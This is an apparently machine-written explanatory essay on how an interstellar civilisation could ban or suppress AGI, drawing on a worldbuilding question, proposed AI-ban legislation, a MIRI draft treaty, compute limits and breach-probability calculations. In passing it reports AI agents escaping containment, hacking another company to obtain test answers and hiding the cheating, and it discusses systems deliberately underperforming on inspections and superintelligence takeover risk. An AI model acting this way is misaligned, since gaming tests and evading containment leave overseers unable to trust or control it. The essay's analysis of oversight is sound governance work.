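# How a far-future interstellar society could prevent or destroy artificial general intelligence

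## The question and its assumptions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an engineered system, electronic or biological, that can do all or nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Many science-fiction settings have starships and colonies but no AGI, and writers need some reason for its absence. Novels and games offer many such reasons. Researchers on AI governance have also drafted treaties that would stop AGI development on Earth, and physicists have calculated how fast ships and signals could travel between stars. This work turns the storytelling problem into a fairly practical question of how a society living around many stars could keep AGI from existing or get rid of it.

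A user of a worldbuilding site, where writers check the logic of invented settings, stated the problem precisely in *Assuming AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) is possible, how would it be prevented*. Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites, now hosts the post. The poster had earlier asked for a believable reason why a science-fiction universe would have no super AI, and rewrote the question hoping to escape the site's "Idea Generation" tag. The poster would judge answers to the new version by how rational they were under the stated conditions and by the real science in them. In a similar post on the same site, *How to avert AI. as a main player in the future?*, the writer wanted only something plausible.

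### The six assumptions

The Codidact question starts from these conditions:

- The date is 300 years from now.
- The laws of physics are today's, though people understand them better.
- Humanity, and possibly similar aliens, has advanced in every other technology and has settled distant star systems.
- AGI is possible, in hardware or in biotechnology. Consciousness has no special ingredient that technology cannot reproduce.
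- Societies and economies are diverse, and numerous groups want AGI, mostly to compete economically.
- AGIs, where they appear, have a variety of goals and values, depending on who made them.

The poster does not accept "it's just not possible" as an answer, so something must actively prevent AGI or destroy it. Whatever does this has to keep working, because a developer (any firm, state, colony or group able to attempt an AGI) that gives up this year may try again in ten years, and its competitors may never give up.

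Like the claim that AGI is impossible, several other easy explanations for its absence fail. Lack of interest can't explain it, because many groups expect to profit from AGI. A collapse of industry can't either, because people still fly starships. A writer also can't assume that every AGI, once built, switches itself off or leaves for another galaxy, because AGIs with different makers have different goals and some would stay. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, similarly concluded that making only some AGIs safe is not enough on Earth, and that a proposal needs a mechanism that covers most or nearly all of them.

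Groups that want AGI for profit will weigh its price and the penalties for building it, so a society can try to deter them by raising either. A group that wanted AGI for religious reasons might ignore both. The conditions leave open whether someone has built AGI before, whether the settled systems share a government, and whether the society could use an AGI of its own as a guard.

The assumption that AGI is possible is easy to accept today. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) already described a strong scientific consensus that it is possible. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's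 Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, though he also says researchers still have to solve problems including continual learning and dependable memory.

### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable a human they use as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, to score models as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys commonly define AGI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Requiring a system to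 match "a capable human" on all or nearly all intellectual work is towards the stricter end of this range. This standard depends only on what the system can do, so a vat of engineered neural tissue would count as an AGI if it could do the work.

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues require that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that it finish perhaps ten times sooner. A society that feared only superintelligence might permit AGI and ban anything more capable, but AGI can lead to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could run in parallel: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AGIs working together, and AI that speeds up AI research. They leave open how much friction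 each would meet, so the transition might be quick or slow.

The usual reasons for a ban (a society's prohibition on creating or running AGI, however enforced) concern control, power and people's place in the world. An AGI might act in ways its makers never intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a powerful AGI could be dangerous merely because it is indifferent to human survival, and that extra resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. An AGI that obeys its owners could give them overwhelming military, economic or political power. If AGIs do most jobs better than people, people first lose their work and then, as they leave more decisions to machines, lose the ability to replace the machines. Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could supplant companies, nations and civilisation as a whole, as well as individuals.

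### Prevention, suppression and eradication

The poster asked how AGI could be "prevented or removed", which covers three outcomes. Under prevention, nobody ever builds an AGI. Under suppression, developers occasionally build one, and an enforcer (whoever detects and acts against breaches of the ban) stops each one. Under eradication, no AGI remains anywhere and none can return.

Prevention fails permanently once the first AGI exists. A post on the forum LessWrong, *is it possible to prevent agi*, likewise argues that humanity can in theory prevent AGI only until an independent AGI exists. Suppression can still work after that if the enforcer acts before the AGI spreads or becomes too strong to stop, so it depends above all on speed.

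Eradication is the hardest to be sure of. As Genewein and colleagues point out, digital computers copy programs and memory states perfectly. An operator can therefore back up an AI, halt it and restore it later on a different machine. An enforcer who destroys every running copy may have missed a stored one. Even if every copy is gone, the people who built the AGI could build another from memory or notes, so eradication also requires that AGI be unable to return.

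Any of these outcomes would satisfy the poster. But if a writer's setting includes a past war against thinking machines, prevention has already failed, and the writer has to make suppression or eradication credible.

### Light delay and the size of the setting

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Light delay is the time a signal takes to cross a distance at the speed of light, the fastest anything can travel. The poster allows new discoveries but keeps the laws of physics, so on a strict reading nobody, including an AGI, has faster-than-light ships or messages. Genewein and colleagues also count the speed of light among the limits that apply even to a superintelligence.

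Engineers already have to work around light delay. On 18 November 2026 Voyager 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1977, became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. It had stopped returning data a few days earlier, and the engineers trying to find out why must wait two days for the response to each command. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take eight and a half years. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) says that lags of several years rule out coordination between transmitter and receiver.

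Ships are far slower than signals. At 17 kilometres per second, Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026), a paper on finding nearby alien civilisations, treats 1% of light speed as plausible for an old technological civilisation. Daedalus, a British design study of the 1970s, proposed a rocket that would reach 12.3% by igniting 250 small fusion explosions a second for four years. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) gives up to 20% for very small probes with sails that lasers push from Earth. Settlers could not use those sails, which have no means of braking and, by Bailer-Jones's estimate, can carry perhaps a few grams.

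Settlers have to stop, and stopping is expensive. The rocket equation gives a ship's change in speed, Δv, as

Δv = v_e × ln(M_i / M_f),

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust, M_i is the mass of the ship at the start and M_f is its mass once it has burned its fuel. Braking at the target doubles Δv, which squares the mass ratio. Take an exhaust speed of 5% of light speed, roughly what a rocket would get by turning all the energy of its nuclear fuel into exhaust motion. To reach a tenth of light speed and fly past the target, the ship must start at about 7.4 times its final mass. To reach the same speed and then stop, it must start at about 55 times. With the slower exhaust of the Daedalus design, 3.3% of light speed, the ratios are about 21 and 430. A heavy ship could save some of that fuel by using a magnetic sail tens or hundreds of kilometres across to brake against the thin gas between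 the stars. A tenth of light speed is therefore a generous assumption for a settler ship, but physics permits it.

At that speed a ship covers 30 light-years in 300 years. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) counts 336 systems of stars and brown dwarfs within 10 parsecs (32.6 light-years) of the Sun. Brown dwarfs are bodies too light to burn hydrogen as stars do. If systems are spread evenly through space, their number grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius of 30 light-years holds 336 × (30 / 32.6)³, or about 260. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table, all of which assume a departure today.

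| Craft | Share of light speed | Distance in 300 years | Systems within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 0.006% | 0.02 light-years | none beyond the Sun's |
| Slow starship | 1% | 3 light-years | none beyond the Sun's |
| Settler ship (assumed speed) | 10% | 30 light-years | about 260 |
| Daedalus design, flyby only | 12.3% | 37 light-years | about 490 |
| Laser-driven sail, flyby only | 20% | 60 light-years | about 2,100 |

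Ships at 1% of light speed would not reach even Proxima Centauri in time. A future with any settled star systems after 300 years already implies ships faster than about 1.4% of light speed, and "distant" can hardly mean more than a few tens of light-years. (Aliens, if the setting has them, may have started earlier and may live much farther out.)

The figure of 260 is an upper limit, because ships for the farthest systems would have to leave now. If we assume that the first settlers leave 100 years from now, they get no farther than 20 light-years, and the count falls to just under 80. Even if ships left today, half of the colonies would be less than about 60 years old, because half of the 260 systems are more than about 24 light-years away. Most of the society's industry would probably still be close to the Sun.

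News from a colony at the edge takes 30 years to reach Earth and 60 years to reach a colony on the opposite side. If systems are scattered at random at this density, the nearest neighbour is on average about four light-years away, roughly the distance from the Sun to Proxima Centauri.

An AGI that consists of software can also travel as a signal, and the time needed to transmit it depends on the equipment at both ends. Bailer-Jones describes two studies of a link from Proxima Centauri to Earth. One link, with a receiver 30 metres across, would deliver 266 bits per second. The other, with an array of receivers equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres across, would deliver 390 million bits per second. Suppose an AGI takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The first link would need about 950 years to transmit it, and the second less than six hours. The signal would then take 4.25 years to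 reach Earth, while a ship at a tenth of light speed would take 42.5 years.

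## Choosing what to forbid and how reliable the ban must be

A ban on AGI needs a definition that inspectors can apply without consulting Earth, because an inspector 30 light-years away would wait 60 years for an answer. Lawmakers can define the forbidden machine by its abilities, its design or the resources it uses (computing power or energy). Each of these definitions covers some harmless machines, misses some AGIs and lets developers build machines that fall just short of it. Mistakes are also more serious than they would be on one planet, because a small yearly chance of failure in each star system adds up over many systems and several centuries.

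### Defining AGI by ability

Under a ban based on ability, inspectors test systems, and the law forbids any that meet the definition of AGI. The same tests work for electronic AI, engineered brain tissue and brain emulations, which are computer models detailed enough to think like the particular brains they copy.

Wording a ban is harder than it sounds. In September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It is not law and is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of domains or tasks. When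 they introduced the bill, they instead defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

The earlier wording would forbid AGI as well as superintelligence, because it includes systems that only match people. The later wording would allow a system that equals people at everything, as long as it could not disempower humanity, which both versions forbid separately. A society that wants no AGI at all needs something like the earlier wording, but "a broad range" also covers harmless machines. For example, a hospital system that beats the staff at diagnosis, scheduling, translation and record-keeping is nowhere near an AGI, but it arguably covers a broad range of tasks.

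A developer can keep a system below an ability limit by leaving out one ability. If the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* count equally, a system with full marks in nine of them and no long-term memory scores 90%, and its owner can add the memory after an inspection. The phrase about easy modification would cover this, but someone would then have to decide whether a change that takes 20 engineers a year counts as easy.

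A system could also score badly on purpose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Inspectors who rely on test scores have to assume that some systems will do the same.

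The worst problem is that inspectors can only test a system that already exists, so even a perfectly accurate test would detect AGI only after prevention had failed. Inspectors could test unfinished systems at intervals and stop any that came close to AGI, but that would mean setting the legal limit well below AGI and banning a lot of useful software.

### Defining it by compute or energy

A ban could limit the resources needed to build an AGI, which regulators can measure before one exists. Such bans usually limit compute, the amount of calculation available or used, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). Weather forecasting, fusion research and starship design might also need enormous calculations, so the limit would restrict them unless the law exempted them. Developers could then disguise an AGI project as exempt work.

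A compute limit misses any AGI that needs less calculation than lawmakers expected. Better algorithms lower the requirement over time, so a fixed limit gets weaker. Living tissue may not perform countable operations, and a human brain uses only about 20 watts.

Developers can also divide the work between many owners or spread it over many years. If a forbidden machine could train an AGI in three months, a legal machine 200 times slower could do it in 50 years. Few companies today would wait that long, but a colony whose founders spent decades on a starship might. The law would have to limit the total computation a project uses as well as the speed of the machine, and inspectors would have to recognise when several owners are working on the same project.

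Limits on a colony's total energy are close to useless in a society with starships. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, enough to run a one-gigawatt data centre for some 14,000 years. Anyone who can launch such a ship has enough power for an AGI, so an energy limit would have to apply to individual computing sites.

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone's essay on dangers that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation, considers a more general cap, under which nobody could own enough resources to start such a disaster. Stone concedes that the cap would not address dangers that need little energy, and that several groups could pool their resources. Both problems also apply to AGI. Setting the cap for AGI would also require knowing the minimum compute an AGI needs, which nobody knows.

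### Defining it by design

Aguirre defines AGI as a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting for long periods without human direction, generality means the range of tasks the system can do, and intelligence means how well it does them. A system that lacks any one of these falls outside the definition, so a society could ban AGI and still keep a system that designs proteins brilliantly but does nothing else, or a broadly knowledgeable adviser that only answers questions.

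Interstellar settlers would miss autonomous machines more than people on Earth would. The crew of a ship on a 40-year crossing might want a caretaker that can handle any fault without help, and a new colony might want one too, since advice from home would arrive years late. Such a caretaker may well have all three properties, in which case a ban based on Aguirre's definition would forbid it.

Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to add later. A developer could sell a general, highly intelligent system that only answers questions, and a customer could write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. Or the developer could sell 50 narrow systems and leave the customer to connect them. An inspector who looks at each product separately would find nothing illegal, so the law has to cover combinations of systems and what customers do with them.

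The Sanders–Casar bill is broader and bans traits that might appear on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and it is illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

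This list would miss very few AGIs, because AI research is intellectual work that nearly any AGI could automate. But the list also covers many systems that aren't AGI. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI now in use. Read literally, the list might also include a poker program that bluffs.

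Developers would argue over the word "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in the research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, though "automate" has no such qualifier. A more careful developer might divide the research among several programs, one to propose experiments, one to write the code and one to read the results, and say that none of them automates the process.

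A society could use several of these lines at once. Inspectors could use a compute limit to choose which projects to visit, precursor traits to decide when to halt one, and an ability test to cover biological systems and anything else the other rules missed. But as the law forbids more kinds of useful software, more people have a reason to break it.

### The chance of at least one breach

A breach is one creation of an AGI in spite of the ban. Let p be the chance of a breach in one star system in one year, by any route, whether through fraud, accident, a loophole or a bribed inspector. The chance that this system gets through the year without one is 1 − p. If systems and years are independent of each other, the chance that N systems all get through T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself NT times. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

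1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Assume 100 systems and 300 years, which makes 30,000 system-years. The expected number of breaches is simply NTp.

| Yearly chance in each system (assumed) | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 285,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

Even if each star system averaged only one breach in 10,000 years, a society of 100 systems would average one AGI per century. For a 90% chance of no breach across 30,000 independent opportunities, the probability p of a breach at each one must satisfy (1 − p)^30,000 = 0.9, so p is about 1 in 285,000.

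The requirement for each developer is stricter. Assuming 20 independent developers in every system, there are 600,000 developer-years, and each developer must have a yearly chance of no more than about 1 in 5.7 million. Treating developers under one government as independent is probably too pessimistic. In a comment under Stone's first post on galactic disasters, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a well-governed star system is stronger than its most irresponsible citizen, even if a galaxy is only as strong as its most irresponsible system. If so, doubling a system's population need not double its risk, though doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the galaxy's. On that view, N should count governments rather than developers, because a good inspectorate can watch 20 developers at once.

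N should also exclude colonies that could not build an AGI. If only 20 of the 100 systems have the necessary industry, the target eases to about 1 in 57,000. A 40-year-old colony may still import its computers, even though the poster says humanity has advanced in every other technology.

The settlers also could not have accumulated the 30,000 system-years by the poster's date. If ships left today at a tenth of light speed, they could reach all 260 or so systems within 30 light-years in about 300 years. If they settled each system as early as possible, the number of settled systems would grow with the cube of time, and the total after 300 years would be 260 × 300 / 4, or 19,500 system-years. For a 90% chance of reaching that date without a breach, p would have to be about 1 in 185,000. Over the next 300 years, the same systems would add 78,000 system-years, four times as many, even if nobody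 settled anywhere new. It is therefore easier for a writer to justify a setting that has had no breaches so far than a character's promise that none will occur in the next 300 years.

A clean record also provides little information about p. If 100 systems go 300 years without a breach, statisticians can be 95% confident only that p is below about 1 in 10,000. If p were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a breach in the next 300 years would be 95%. A society might have reached 1 in 285,000 and be unable to show it from its own history. Ord makes a related point, that survival depends on how low the actual probability is and does not require people to be equally certain of it.

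### Stone's argument and Ord's 100 billion systems

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, used the same kind of reasoning to argue that a catastrophe is nearly certain. Some disasters could destroy a civilisation however widely it has spread. Colonies in different star systems become independent because messages take years and cultures drift apart. If each colony has even a tiny chance of starting such a disaster in a given period, the chance that one eventually does approaches 100% as the number of colonies and the time elapsed grow. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale, but the argument holds for any motive, and for accidents.

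Stone's list of such disasters includes superintelligence, which Stone rates as certainly possible and gives an 80% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if someone sets it off. Most other entries depend on unknown physics. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. Partly for that reason, Stone is less sure of the conclusion than the near-100% figure suggests. The "probably" in the title meant just over 50%, and in the later essay Stone's odds that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation vary between 20% and 70% depending on the day. This doubt doesn't apply to a ban on AGI, because the poster stipulates that AGI is possible.

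Ord wrote in a comment on Stone's post that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Ord thought it might not be that hard to get the risk on one world down to 1% per century within a few centuries. To keep the total at 1% across 100 billion worlds, each would have to get down to about 1 in 10 trillion per century, and Ord was much less sure that this is possible.

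The poster's society is much smaller, with 260 systems. To meet the same overall target of 1% per century, each system's yearly chance of failure can be at most about 1 in 2.6 million. That is extremely demanding, but it is nearly 400 million times looser than the limit for Ord's galaxy.

### Where the argument can fail

The formula treats colonies as independent, but they may not be. Stone's later essay notes that if computers with the same program ran every star system, they would all do roughly the same thing, and the chance of a disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. The same problem applies, less severely, to any society whose colonies copy their laws and inspection methods from Earth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared design has a serious flaw, which gives every system a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and that otherwise the ban never fails. The average p is still 1 in 10,000,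 but the chance of at least one breach in 30,000 system-years is now 1% instead of 95%. If the design is flawed, there would be about 300 breaches, or one a year.

Uniform colonies are therefore safer from a first breach but would be worse off if one came. But keeping colonies uniform by copying is hard to sustain for centuries, and the poster assumes diverse societies with varied goals and values. That assumption also more or less rules out a possibility Stone considers, that advanced civilisations might converge on the same values and all decide against reckless experiments.

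The average risk is also misleading when systems differ. Suppose 99 systems each have a 1 in 10 million chance of a breach per year, and one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over 300 years, the chance of at least one breach is about 26%, and nearly all of it comes from the one lax system. An enforcer would reduce the total risk far more by tightening the ban there than by perfecting it in the other 99. One colony can also raise the risk in others. If it publishes an inexpensive way to build AGI, that information travels at light speed and raises p everywhere it arrives.

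The formula also assumes that p stays the same every year. A constant p, however small, makes a breach certain in the long run, but a p that falls fast enough does not. For example, if 100 systems each start with a yearly breach chance of 1 in 100,000, the society expects 0.1 breaches in the first century. If the yearly chance then halves every century, the expected total over all future time is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2, and the chance that a breach ever happens is about 18%.

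A slower decline isn't enough. If the chance of a breach falls to a half of its first-century level in the second century, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, the sum still grows without limit. A breach is then again certain eventually, although only about 40% likely in the first 10,000 years. This is why Ord says that the risk has to fall by some constant fraction each century. Expansion makes this harder, because the number of systems settled grows with the cube of time if settlers keep moving outwards at a steady speed. The chance of a breach in each system then has to fall faster than the inverse fourth power of time for the total to stay finite. Halving the chance every century is eventually fast enough, but the society has to survive the early centuries first.

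We can only guess whether p would fall at all. Lukas Finnveden and a commenter called Buck, replying to Stone, expected people to work out a solution, such as AI monitors that travel with settlers and stop them from breaking the law. But better algorithms and cheaper hardware make an AGI easier to build, so a society that relies on a fixed compute limit should expect p to rise.

The last premise, that one breach is fatal, is true by definition if the aim is pure prevention. Suppression is more forgiving because only breaches that escape the enforcer count. Suppose each of the society's 100 systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach each year, so that the society expects three breaches in 300 years. If the enforcer independently stops 96.5% of breaches before they spread, the chance that none escapes is back to 90%. Setting the legal limit early, such as by banning precursor traits, also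 makes some violations tolerable. If only one violation in 100 would turn into an AGI before inspectors reached it, the society could tolerate a violation about every 28 years across all its systems and keep the same 90% chance.

Stone first argued that a hostile superintelligence anywhere would defeat any defence, because destruction is easier than protection. Stone's example was that nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, though countries took thousands of years to build. Finnveden replied that defenders probably have the advantage across interstellar distances, and put the chance that attackers have it at under 50%. Stone also leans towards this view in the later essay.

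If defenders can hold out, having many systems has benefits as well as risks. Ord illustrates this with a simple model that uses admittedly arbitrary numbers. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The risk of losing every planet is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest at around six planets, where the chance of losing all six separately is 1 in 1 million, and rises to 63% at 1 million planets. If most AGIs could be confined to the system where they were built, a society of a few dozen systems might be safer than one planet, though it would be more likely to have an AGI somewhere.

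## Controlling computing hardware and research

To keep breaches as rare as the ban requires, an enforcer has to stop most projects long before they produce an AGI. A developer needs people, ideas, data, electricity and computing hardware. Ideas and data are very easy to copy, and a society with starships has plenty of electricity. Chips are easier to control because somebody has to manufacture each one and inspectors can count them.

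### Why chips come first

Companies train today's AI models by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a very large body of data. They do this on specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. TSMC fabricates the processors and joins them to memory from only three manufacturers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. In 2025, four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins it to the processors (Epoch AI, *AI chip supply chain constraints*).

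Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for large data centres. The supply chain from factory to buyer is narrow enough to monitor. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many small ones work together as one.

Hardware controls work best before the first AGI exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Stopping people from running a finished AGI therefore requires finding far smaller groups of chips than stopping them from training it.

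### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

The most detailed plan for such controls is a 15-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty is mainly aimed at superintelligence, but it is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so most of the plan would also suit a ban on AGI.

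The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. It would first limit training by banning runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit the trained model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict them in advance.

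The draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of 2025. Many are public and nobody can withdraw them, so the draft allows people to keep running them but forbids retraining them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To make these limits enforceable, the draft forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, register them and move them to declared sites.

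Monitors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at one of these sites. Any factory whose chips they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. At the sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and whistleblowers are offered protection and asylum. Given credible evidence of a forbidden project, other members may impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others may still attack any forbidden project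 it starts afterwards.

Under the proposal, the halt would probably last decades, until superintelligence is safe to build. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. A society that wants no AGI at all would have to keep the controls in place indefinitely.

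Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will is missing. The details seem well suited to one planet over a few decades. Over longer periods, the small unmonitored clusters become a problem, because sixteen H100s running for 300 years, with worn-out chips replaced, would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 150 times the upper limit. An interstellar version would therefore have to cap each project's total computation, and it would need a substitute for the 24-hour inspections when inspectors are light-years away.

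### How better methods erode a compute limit

Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it rises by a factor of 3 to 60 a year for recent AI. At a factor of 3, training a model of the same ability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The high one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, the MIRI paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes was 60 times a year, and the median was 16 times.

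Other estimates vary almost as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and admits that this estimate might change from day to day. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

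The exact figure matters less than one might expect, because all of these rates are far too fast for a fixed limit. Let C be the compute needed for an AGI today, L the legal limit, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. An AGI becomes possible within the limit after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(g) years.

Nobody knows C, so the table uses an assumed value of 10²⁷ FLOP to show when an AGI would fit under each of the two limits in the MIRI agreement.

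| Yearly gain in efficiency (assumed) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 3 | 5 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 1.6 times | 15 | 24 |
| 10% | 72 | 121 |
| 2.3% | about 300 | about 500 |

If efficiency tripled every year, the agreement's upper limit would protect the society for just over six years. If efficiency improved by 10% a year, the limit would last about 72 years. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to last 300 years, efficiency must improve by less than about 2.3% a year, doubling no more than once every 30 years.

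Lawmakers can lower the limit as methods improve, and the MIRI agreement includes a fast procedure for this. But a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress if methods become 3 times as efficient each year, or 24 years if they improve by 10% a year. Each cut also makes violations harder to find, because breaking a lower limit takes fewer chips. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how efficiently chips run, training an AGI in one year with 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it takes only 32, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

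One reason to think efficiency would improve more slowly under a ban is that some of the recent gains came from copying existing models, and a society that had never built an AGI would have none to copy. DistilBERT, a language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

The other reason is that some methods help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the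 trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

This is encouraging for a compute cap, because the cap would then also slow the progress that undermines it. However, Epoch AI notes that the largest figure extrapolates the experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Progress would also have to slow enormously. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 2.3% a year is 48 times slower than tripling every year, and 20 times slower than even Gundlach's estimate.

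### Restricting research

A cap on compute could reduce efficiency gains further by making experiments impossible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests how much difference this would have made. The study lists 36 training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

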